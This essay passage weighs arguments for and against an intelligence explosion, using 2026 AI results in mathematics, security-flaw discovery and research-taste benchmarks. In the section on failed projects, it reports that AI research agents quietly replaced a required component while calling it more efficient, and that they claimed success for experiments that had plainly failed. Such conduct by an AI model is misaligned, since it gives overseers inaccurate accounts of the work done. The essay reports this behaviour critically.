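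AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into parts. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045. AI Impacts replies that their evidence is too qualitative to support this. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, one needs some measure of the rate of progress and the amount of work left to rule out success by a particular date.

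Developments since 2011 have mostly contradicted Allen and Greaves on the third route. Companies have built very capable AI from scratch, without a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but AI researchers avoided it by using a different method. This also shows that it is risky to judge a field by the difficulty of the one method that currently seems necessary.

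Their description of irregular progress has held up better. The transformer came suddenly, and nobody could have scheduled it. But as the 400 problems illustrate, irregular discoveries can still produce a steady total. Whether the brake could prevent an explosion depends on the return to research. Part of the brake may be specific to people, who need years of training in each specialism and can master only a few. This might limit an AI model less if it has learned from the literature of every field.

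### Chollet's argument for linear progress

According to *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet Chollet thought physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He concluded that progress is linear because growth in resources only offsets the growing difficulty of research.

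To support this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 points of effort to spend on whichever remaining discoveries give the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

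Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, but his figures don't fall by a constant factor. The second is 61% lower than the first, while the third is only 21% lower than the second. Working through his assumptions gives a different rule. The total impact of the first $n$ researchers is roughly

$$816 \times \sqrt{n}$$

until about 17 of them have had their turn. Over that range, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. Effort that grows exponentially therefore produces progress that also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Progress slows further only when the supply of discoveries starts to run out, and 50 researchers are enough to make all of them.

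So linear progress does not follow from the simulation. Progress would be linear only if difficulty rose exponentially at exactly the rate that cancels the growth in resources, and Chollet gives no reason why the two rates should match.

Chollet makes the same assumption about a self-improving AI. Each discovery helps it make the next one faster, but the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. If each has half the impact of the one before, all the later discoveries together add no more than the first. The AI's total knowledge then approaches a ceiling, and so does its speed. His conclusion that progress falls towards zero follows from these assumptions, but it depends on the one about impact. He allows that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain.

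New fields are the obvious exception to a finite supply. The invention of the transistor, for example, raised the question of what to do with transistors. Chollet replies that such shifts in thinking also come from a finite supply and also get harder to find. That may be true, but he had no data on either supply and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

### Modis's S-curves

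Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, goes further and argues that growth must stop. In the simplest kind of natural growth, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. This produces an S-curve:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the time when the curve reaches half of $M$, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a difference Modis thinks most people would notice. Something that still looks exponential is therefore below about 13% of its ceiling and can still grow at least sevenfold.

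That is a minimum, and arguing against a singularity requires a maximum. Modis derives one by claiming that nothing can seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size. He compares anything smaller to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. In his examples of American oil production, Moore's law and world population, he estimates that growth began to matter at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which leaves at most 14-fold growth after that point.

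Computing breaks this rule. Personal computers already mattered a great deal in 1992, and over the next 30 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about 33,000-fold, at one doubling every two years. In 2012, Modis also expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Thorstad cites a 33-million-fold increase from 1972 to 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. That is the same pace as in the four decades before Modis wrote, so there was little sign of levelling off by 2022. Modis's forecast for the internet was also too low. He predicted that use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% within about ten years, though he expected it to rise again once poorer countries had better infrastructure. Use in those countries is now well above 50%.

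These failures do not refute the general claim that growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil accepts that claim for any single technology, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology in such a series. Modis answers that the series itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

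Modis is probably right that growth eventually levels off, but it is hard to tell from the curve when that will happen. In his oil example, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, so more than ninety years of data did not show where the ceiling was. In any case, a ceiling rules out a fast takeoff only if it is close to the starting point.

### What counts as a unit of knowledge

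Measuring whether knowledge grows exponentially or linearly requires a unit of knowledge, and the choice of unit can determine the answer. According to figures from Bloom and colleagues, chip research became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each doubling of the transistor count is one unit of progress, but more than 100,000 times as productive if each transistor is one unit.

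Papers and patents are easy to count, but both sides can misuse the counts. Optimists cite their growth as evidence of accelerating progress, but Chollet objects that the number of patents mainly measures how many people work in a field. AI makes the counts even less reliable by making papers easier to write. Submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server for mathematics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but knowledge of combinatorics surely didn't double. If papers double while major results rise by half, a sceptic could mistake the lower average contribution per paper for declining productivity, even though knowledge is growing faster.

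Data can also grow much faster than understanding. Kurzweil points out that critics of the Human Genome Project expected it to take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. He is right that sequencing got exponentially faster, but a sequence doesn't explain what each gene does. Nordmann similarly argues that chips that run many tests on a single drop of blood add measurements when doctors already have more than they can use.

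Nordmann measures progress by its effect on people's lives. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived until the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. He thinks he has seen much less change since his birth in 1956. This is a reasonable way to judge what technology is worth, but the result depends on which inventions one lists. In the comments, a reader listed dozens from Nordmann's lifetime.

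The best available measures avoid such choices by using fixed problems, such as a list of open conjectures or the time a program needs for a set task. But most work in physics, chemistry and biology can't be scored this way, and other scientists have to judge its value. Problems that can be scored numerically also tend to have answers that are easy to check, which favours AI.

### What happened when AI joined the search

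In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collect public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether any of them show discovery speeding up around January 2026. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and warn that some mistakes probably remain. The records all end by mid-August, so they miss the many AI results in mathematics and computer science that autumn.

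The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of software security flaws. The last column of the table assumes that discoveries continued at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August | 2.8 times |
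| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August | 2.5 times |

AI found many of these flaws. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws have any record of AI involvement, but companies do not always record how they found a flaw. Growth was smaller among the flaws that matter most, those that attackers are known to have used. These rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all disclosed flaws rose 45%, although attackers often take months to use a new flaw.

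Security resembles the example with 400 problems because software contains many flaws that people can look for separately and confirm with a test. METR suggests that the acceleration might simply reflect how much money people are spending on the search. If so, it is still evidence that discovery responds to effort, at least for problems of this kind.

In mathematics, METR found a likely but less certain acceleration. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the 100 open problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. From Green's revision of the list in December 2025 to mid-August 2026, people and AI systems resolved two more problems and half of another. Even if all three count in full, there was about a one in ten chance of resolving at least that many in the same time at the old rate. Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems shows a clearer rise, but METR had to guess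 when problems were resolved from the years of the papers cited, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unknown reasons.

Algorithms showed no clear acceleration, though some improved at a very steady rate. The chess program Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026 on fixed hardware, or around 50 a year. Nobody could have listed the improvements in advance, but their total effect was fairly predictable. Popper's second step does not distinguish between predicting specific improvements and predicting their total effect.

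Language-model training has improved much faster. Since 2019, programmers have made training a small model to GPT-2's level about 700 times as efficient, or roughly 2.5 times a year. That is close to the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI research. But this average includes long pauses, such as January to August 2025, when there was little progress. It also does not show how fast efficiency would improve with a fixed research effort, because effort in AI research grew quickly over the same period.

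Older problems fit the complexity brake better. The best proven exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 together lowered it by only 0.0024. Programs for planning and scheduling problems once roughly doubled in speed every year, but the commercial program Gurobi became only about 1.4 times as fast over four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

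METR is puzzled that progress in algorithms has not accelerated, because AI systems have set several records on individual optimisation problems. The systems may be worse at this work than at finding security flaws, or people may be spending less on it. AI companies also have strong reasons to keep their best improvements secret. If they do, public records would omit much of the progress that matters most to an intelligence explosion. METR later assessed Anthropic and found faster progress inside the company.

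## Whether AI has the creativity that research needs

Increasing research effort tenfold hardly helps if progress depends on an idea that the researchers' methods cannot produce. The first premise of the explosion argument is that AI will do AI research as well as the best humans. Whether it will therefore depends partly on what kinds of new ideas AI can have.

### Combining, exploring and changing the framework

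In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways of arriving at one. A person can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, for example by using a method from one field on a problem from another. A person can explore the possibilities that a framework's rules already allow, as chess players do when they work out a new opening. Or a person can change the framework itself, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Geometers did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

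The boundaries between kinds of creativity are vague. The transformer kept attention, a mechanism that language models already used alongside an older design, and dropped the older design. That could count as a new combination of known parts, or as a new framework because nearly all later language models follow it. So a researcher who was only good at combining known ideas might still occasionally produce something as important as the transformer.

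### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, sets a stricter standard. Following Popper, he thinks that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising the guesses, and that anything that thinks must do the same. His case against present-day AI has four steps:

1. Evidence doesn't contain explanations. Somebody has to guess one before evidence can count for or against it. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, can choose among existing guesses or adjust them, but can't produce a new one.
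2. The search for explanations has no fixed goal. What counts as a good answer, and which questions are worth asking, are also ideas, and people revise them as they go.
3. Programmers make AI by fixing a goal and confining the program to whatever helps to reach it. Every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has narrowed the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate.
4. This method therefore leads away from creativity, however well the programs perform, and anyone who wants a creative program will have to give it up.

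More data would not give AI the creativity that research needs, because data can only test guesses that somebody has already made. A faster search would not help either, because its goal would still be fixed.

Deutsch accepts that a program could be creative. He holds that all thinking is computation and that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, so a computer could in principle think whatever a brain can. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a program that really thinks. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* reports that Deutsch has called AGI inevitable but very hard, and has denied that progress in AI is progress towards it. In his essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argues that programmers can't specify creativity the way they specify everything else a program does. He wants a better theory of how people create explanations before anyone tries to write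 an AGI.

Deutsch does not count a program as creative if its makers decided in advance what would count as success. Whether they understand how the program works doesn't matter, because evolution produced creative minds without anyone understanding how.

Evolution is also the biggest difficulty for his fourth step. By Deutsch's own account, natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who copied their culture well. It didn't favour innovation, because progress was so slow that hardly anyone benefited from it within a lifetime. Yet the resulting brains could create new explanations. If selection for copying could produce a general ability to create, training a model to predict text or solve checkable problems might do so too. Deutsch could reply that people had to guess the purpose of a complicated behaviour to copy it, and that predicting text requires nothing like this. He may be right,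 but the argument would then depend on what a particular training task requires, and the existence of a fixed goal wouldn't be enough to settle it.

Deutsch's chess example is also dated. He wrote that a mere AI cannot decide to invent a new game. A chess program can't, but a current language model will invent one, though only when somebody asks. That limit is close to where Deutsch now draws the line between AI and general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed for a future model. Deutsch said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". On this view, solving a hard problem is weaker evidence of general intelligence than choosing to work on it.

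Even a fully creative AI would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Deutsch points out that people as creative as we are went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress, which he attributes to cultures that punished new ideas. He also expects the technology that speeds up AI to speed up human thinking too, so he doesn't think AI would leave people far behind.

### The Jacobian conjecture

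The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence on what AI can invent, because nobody has to judge whether they work. One of the clearest is the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that turn one point into another by means of polynomial formulas. The conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every point, in a sense that a simple calculation can test, then it is reversible as a whole. In July, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to this counterexample in three dimensions:

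$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The calculation gives the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume around a point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. Here it is −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is not reversible overall, and the conjecture is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

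In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. The determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, and the map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients between them to make that happen. Blind search is therefore a poor explanation of how Fable found the example, though Tao's count does not show what method it used.

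An explanation of why the example works came afterwards. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if one of those pairs changes slightly, it is still clear which factor is which. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near such a pair but not overall, and a well-chosen three-dimensional slice of it gives the counterexample. Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric reason why that slice works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI supplied no explanation. They can account for which terms appear in the formulas, but not for the coefficients.

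In Boden's terms this was exploration, and very good exploration, since mathematicians had studied these maps for nearly ninety years. It does less well by Deutsch's standard, because AI supplied a fact that nobody knew and the explanation came later. Ramos and colleagues also note that a person, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

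*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The roughly 235 complete solutions are 6% of the problems it attempted. The paper also reports that 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof that a computer can check, and that only 21% were counterexamples. The rest are mostly general arguments, so most of the release did not come from searching for one lucky object, which is how a sceptic might describe the Jacobian result. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computation, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

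Several mathematicians recognised the ideas that the model had combined. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has relied on in his own work, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called those solutions deeply creative. This is combination in Boden's sense, and Sauer's reaction suggests that it should not be treated as the easy kind of creativity. He already knew how surprisingly well the trick worked, but the model's use of it still stunned him.

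The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Before October, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a band of constant width at the edge of the strip. The model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

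The theorem was more surprising than the ideas in its proof. Leech and colleagues quote one reader's verdict of "nothing much" on the method's originality. The proof contains a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by filtering others out), but the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined anyone proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also did not use its standard procedure to produce the proof, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computation.

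Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Dropping a step that mathematicians had thought necessary goes some way towards changing a framework, though the question and the standard for an answer stayed the same.

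### An overturned hypothesis and a record

In late October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of the theory of which problems are hard for computers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no answers meets a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It held that each extra variable must multiply the work by at least some fixed factor above 1. The new algorithms beat any such factor once the problem is large enough. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and people posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

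Refuting the hypothesis affected the field as much as many new frameworks have, because many results depended on it and have now lost their support. But the discovery did not introduce a new framework. AI overturned a belief about the limits of algorithms, which people had already stated precisely and which an algorithm for 3-SAT could always have refuted.

Elliptic curves are a case where the difference matters. They are curves given by certain cubic equations, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions it has in fractions. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that people took 18 years to make their last improvement to the record rank, and that Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31. Claude took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. By 17 October, three mathematicians, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li,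 had "the record again" (theHigherGeometer, 2026), with the only known curve of rank 32 or more. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists its 32 independent solutions.

In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran an article on this race under a headline about "AI's current limits". AI had helped raise the record from 29 to 32, but the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. More searching can raise the record, but it can't show that a limit exists. Proving that would require a different kind of idea, which AI has not yet supplied.

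### Research taste

Creativity in AI research is mostly a matter of choosing what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing training text for a language model. The AI being tested describes an experiment instead of coding it, and a second AI, which is the same in every test, carries it out on a single chip. The first AI then reads the report and decides what to do next. This repeats until it has used 40 hours of computation or 120 hours have passed.

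Twenty-four experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. An AI that gets as far in 20 hours of computation as the best expert got in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The score matters for an intelligence explosion because better research taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

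The scores of the best models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, largely because models have become much quicker at reaching a given level. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computation they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model in which better taste alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, the estimated probability of one rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real AI research as on their eight tasks.

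They also checked whether the models had new ideas by having another AI search the literature and sort 540 submissions into four classes. *Tuned* submissions follow a known recipe, *composed* ones put known parts together in a new way, *modified* ones change the structure of a part, and *invented* ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was classed as invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

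Finding no inventions in 2,140 AI experiments doesn't show that AI can't invent. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Either these tasks don't reward invention, or invention is so rare that a few days' work by good researchers seldom includes any. The sample is also too small to rule out rare inventions. If one experiment in a thousand contained a real invention, there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding none in 2,140. At that rate, a company that ran a million such experiments would have about a thousand inventions, if it could recognise them.

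The tasks are easier than real research because each comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts never did the tasks with the scoring hidden, so it is unclear whether they would have lost as much. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Early on, the best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

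### Anthropic's comparison of research decisions

Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. In sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, it found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only what had happened before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

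These are moments at which people had chosen badly, so 64% can't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic says as much, and it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all research decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second. The model then beats the researcher more than half the time if

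$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q) > 0.5$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.68. Researchers would have to take a wrong turn at more than two out of three decisions, which seems unlikely at a successful laboratory. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence, because the test was the same both times. It shows models getting better at avoiding known mistakes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing how well models choose research problems, which neither of these tests does. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better one in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from chance to human level. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, so a model with excellent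 but unusual taste would do badly on it. Models were also weak on *TastyBench*, which used citations instead of opinions, but citations are a doubtful measure of quality too.

### Projects that failed

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents do nearly all the work of turning an idea into a finished machine learning paper. Each idea came from combining two published papers, and the researchers narrowed more than 135 papers down to four candidate projects. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper on why a certain method of detecting attacks on chatbots does not work. A conference that required AI authors accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one.

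The projects rarely failed for lack of an idea. In one, the agents had to combine a model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible futures. Training ran slowly, so the coding agent replaced the planner with a simpler standard method and called this more efficient. The code then ran, but it no longer tested the project's idea. Trehan and Chopra saw the same drift from the original idea in all three failed projects. Elsewhere, agents continued a comparison even though the baseline method was performing 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless. They also reported success when an experiment had plainly failed, and described modest results as the first of their kind.

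One cause may be the literature that models learn from. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who noticed that models are overconfident in existing methods. Papers seldom record why the obvious approach fails, so a model has little chance to learn it. This would affect creativity as well as reliability, because knowing that the usual methods can't work often leads people to look for a new one.

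Four projects are too few to establish a failure rate. Trehan and Chopra also ran each idea only once or twice, with models from 2025, when the best models had time horizons of under three hours. Newer agents have done much better. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and some of the old faults persist. One of the failed projects relied on a single run, and Fable 5.1 similarly tends not to repeat its runs.

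### Who chose the problem

Sceptics can rightly object that, in all of these successes, people chose the problems and the answers were easy to check. Mathematicians posed the conjectures, OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems, and Anthropic set the agents' goal and wrote the scoring rules.

The solutions can still be creative even though people posed the problems. Andrew Wiles didn't pose Fermat's Last Theorem either, and his proof still counts as creative. Checking doesn't explain the successes, because a proof checker only tests the proofs it is given, and a few hours of computation is far too little to find a long proof by trial and error. The solver in these cases was plainly producing ideas. A model that proposes proofs and a checker that rejects bad ones are close to Deutsch's conjecture and criticism, except that people chose the problem.

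The reply is stronger as a point about how much work goes into posing a question. A conjecture becomes famous because generations of mathematicians noticed a pattern, found the right definitions, stated it precisely and decided that it mattered. A system that starts from the conjecture skips a large part of the research. The results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to combine and explore ideas, but only weak evidence about whether it could have posed the questions.

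It is less clear how much this matters for recursive self-improvement. People have already given AI research a goal, to get more ability out of the same computation, and a laboratory can partly measure progress toward it. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude is good at. If so, an AI that never posed a deep question could still speed up most of AI research. But the switch to the transformer alone produced most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If rare ideas account for that much progress, automating everything else could bring a burst of progress and then a wait for the next rare idea. Much depends on whether AI can find such ideas by combining known parts, as the inventors of the transformer arguably did.

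### A fruitful problem or an adopted concept

Better evidence would be an AI posing a problem or inventing a concept that other researchers then found worth using. The idea should not be in the prompt, so the company would have to publish the prompt for others to check. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI did so for only ten of its proofs. People outside the company should use the idea because it helps with their own work. Somebody would also have to count the failures, because a model that poses ten thousand questions will pose a few good ones by luck. A fair test could mix questions from a model with questions from mathematicians, hide which are which, and compare after a few years how many of each led to work that others built on.

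No known case meets all of these conditions, but a few come close. In 2022, researchers used statistics and AI to find unexpected patterns in elliptic curves, as the Institute for Advanced Study recounts. The patterns became known as murmurations because, when plotted the right way, data from many curves rise and fall together like a flock of starlings. Mathematicians soon set out to explain them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve 'Murmurations' Found With AI Take Flight* (2024). Later work still builds on them, including *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* by Bieri, Costa and colleagues. The problem was fruitful, and it might not exist without AI. But people ran the analysis, saw that the pattern was strange and decided that it deserved an explanation.

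Professional Go players have adopted an idea from AI. They now often invade a corner early in the game at a spot called the 3-3 point, which most of them considered a mistake until AlphaGo and its successors played there. The programs' only goal was to win, and that fixed goal did not prevent them from finding an idea that experts had dismissed. The idea was still within the rules of Go, though, and people had to work out for themselves why it was good.

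The sieve in OpenAI's paper on the zeta function may be the best candidate from 2026 for a concept contributed by AI. Leech and colleagues report that the paper has already led to follow-up work and that four other papers in the release cite it. However, those papers may need only the theorem, which people can use without reading its proof. If number theorists start using the sieve itself on problems the model was never given, AI will have contributed a concept as well as an answer.

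## Whether faster AI progress solves problems outside the computer

The fourth premise of the explosion argument is that the abilities that grow are the ones that solve the world's problems. There are two reasons to doubt it. The first is that discovery can be slow when it takes a long time to find out whether an idea works. A mathematician or a proof checker can judge a proof without waiting for anything to grow, wear out or recover, but few problems in medicine or energy are like that. The second is that people can be slow to use what others have already discovered. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind needed about a week to see that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but the Royal Navy did not make lemon juice a general issue until 1795. More intelligence might have shortened Lind's trial, but it is much less clear that it would have made the navy act sooner.

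### Thinking without experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how to design proteins. It orders some by email, and two days later they assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced technology. Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

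Kelly doubts that faster AI progress alone would solve problems outside the computer, mainly because scientists lack the data. Nobody could work out how the human body ages by reading everything published so far, because the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and getting them takes equipment and time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and an experiment on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but somebody would have to check the simulation against experiments on real cells, which would take the usual time.

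The point about time is stronger than the point about data. Predicting how proteins fold, which the AI does in the scenario Kelly mocks, turned out to need very little new data. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years, and it ran no experiments of its own. So an AI can sometimes learn far more from old experiments than people did. Nobody knows how much more an AI could learn from the existing data on ageing or cancer.

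Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He still concludes that "you can relax", which doesn't follow. His argument is a good reason not to expect cures the day after an AI breakthrough, but it is compatible with a century of medical progress in ten or twenty years.

### Where computers can run the test

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, argued in a 2011 blog post that learning programs can improve only where a computer can accurately simulate the results of what they try. Computers simulate electric circuits and simple mechanics well, but most of the world badly. With the right program, a computer can rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion from orbital data in seconds. But after about 20 years of work on genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, John Koza had produced only about 20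 useful inventions, largely in electronics. Szabo therefore expected large gains in areas that computers can simulate and much smaller ones elsewhere.

He underestimated how much a program could learn without a simulator, since language models got most of their knowledge from text people had written. But his forecast of where progress would be fastest has held up well. The most dramatic results of 2026 came in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

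Szabo also argued that programs could not usefully evolve better versions of themselves, because nobody can simulate a future run of such a program without running it. The same is true of training a language model, but in AI research the training run is itself the experiment, and it happens on a chip. An AI can therefore experiment directly on other AI systems, whereas if it studies Alzheimer's disease it has to wait for results from patients. Szabo's argument better explains why other sciences might lag behind AI research than why AI research itself could not progress rapidly.

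### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence does not belong to a brain alone, but to a brain together with its body, its surroundings and its culture. Improving only the brain would then do little. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

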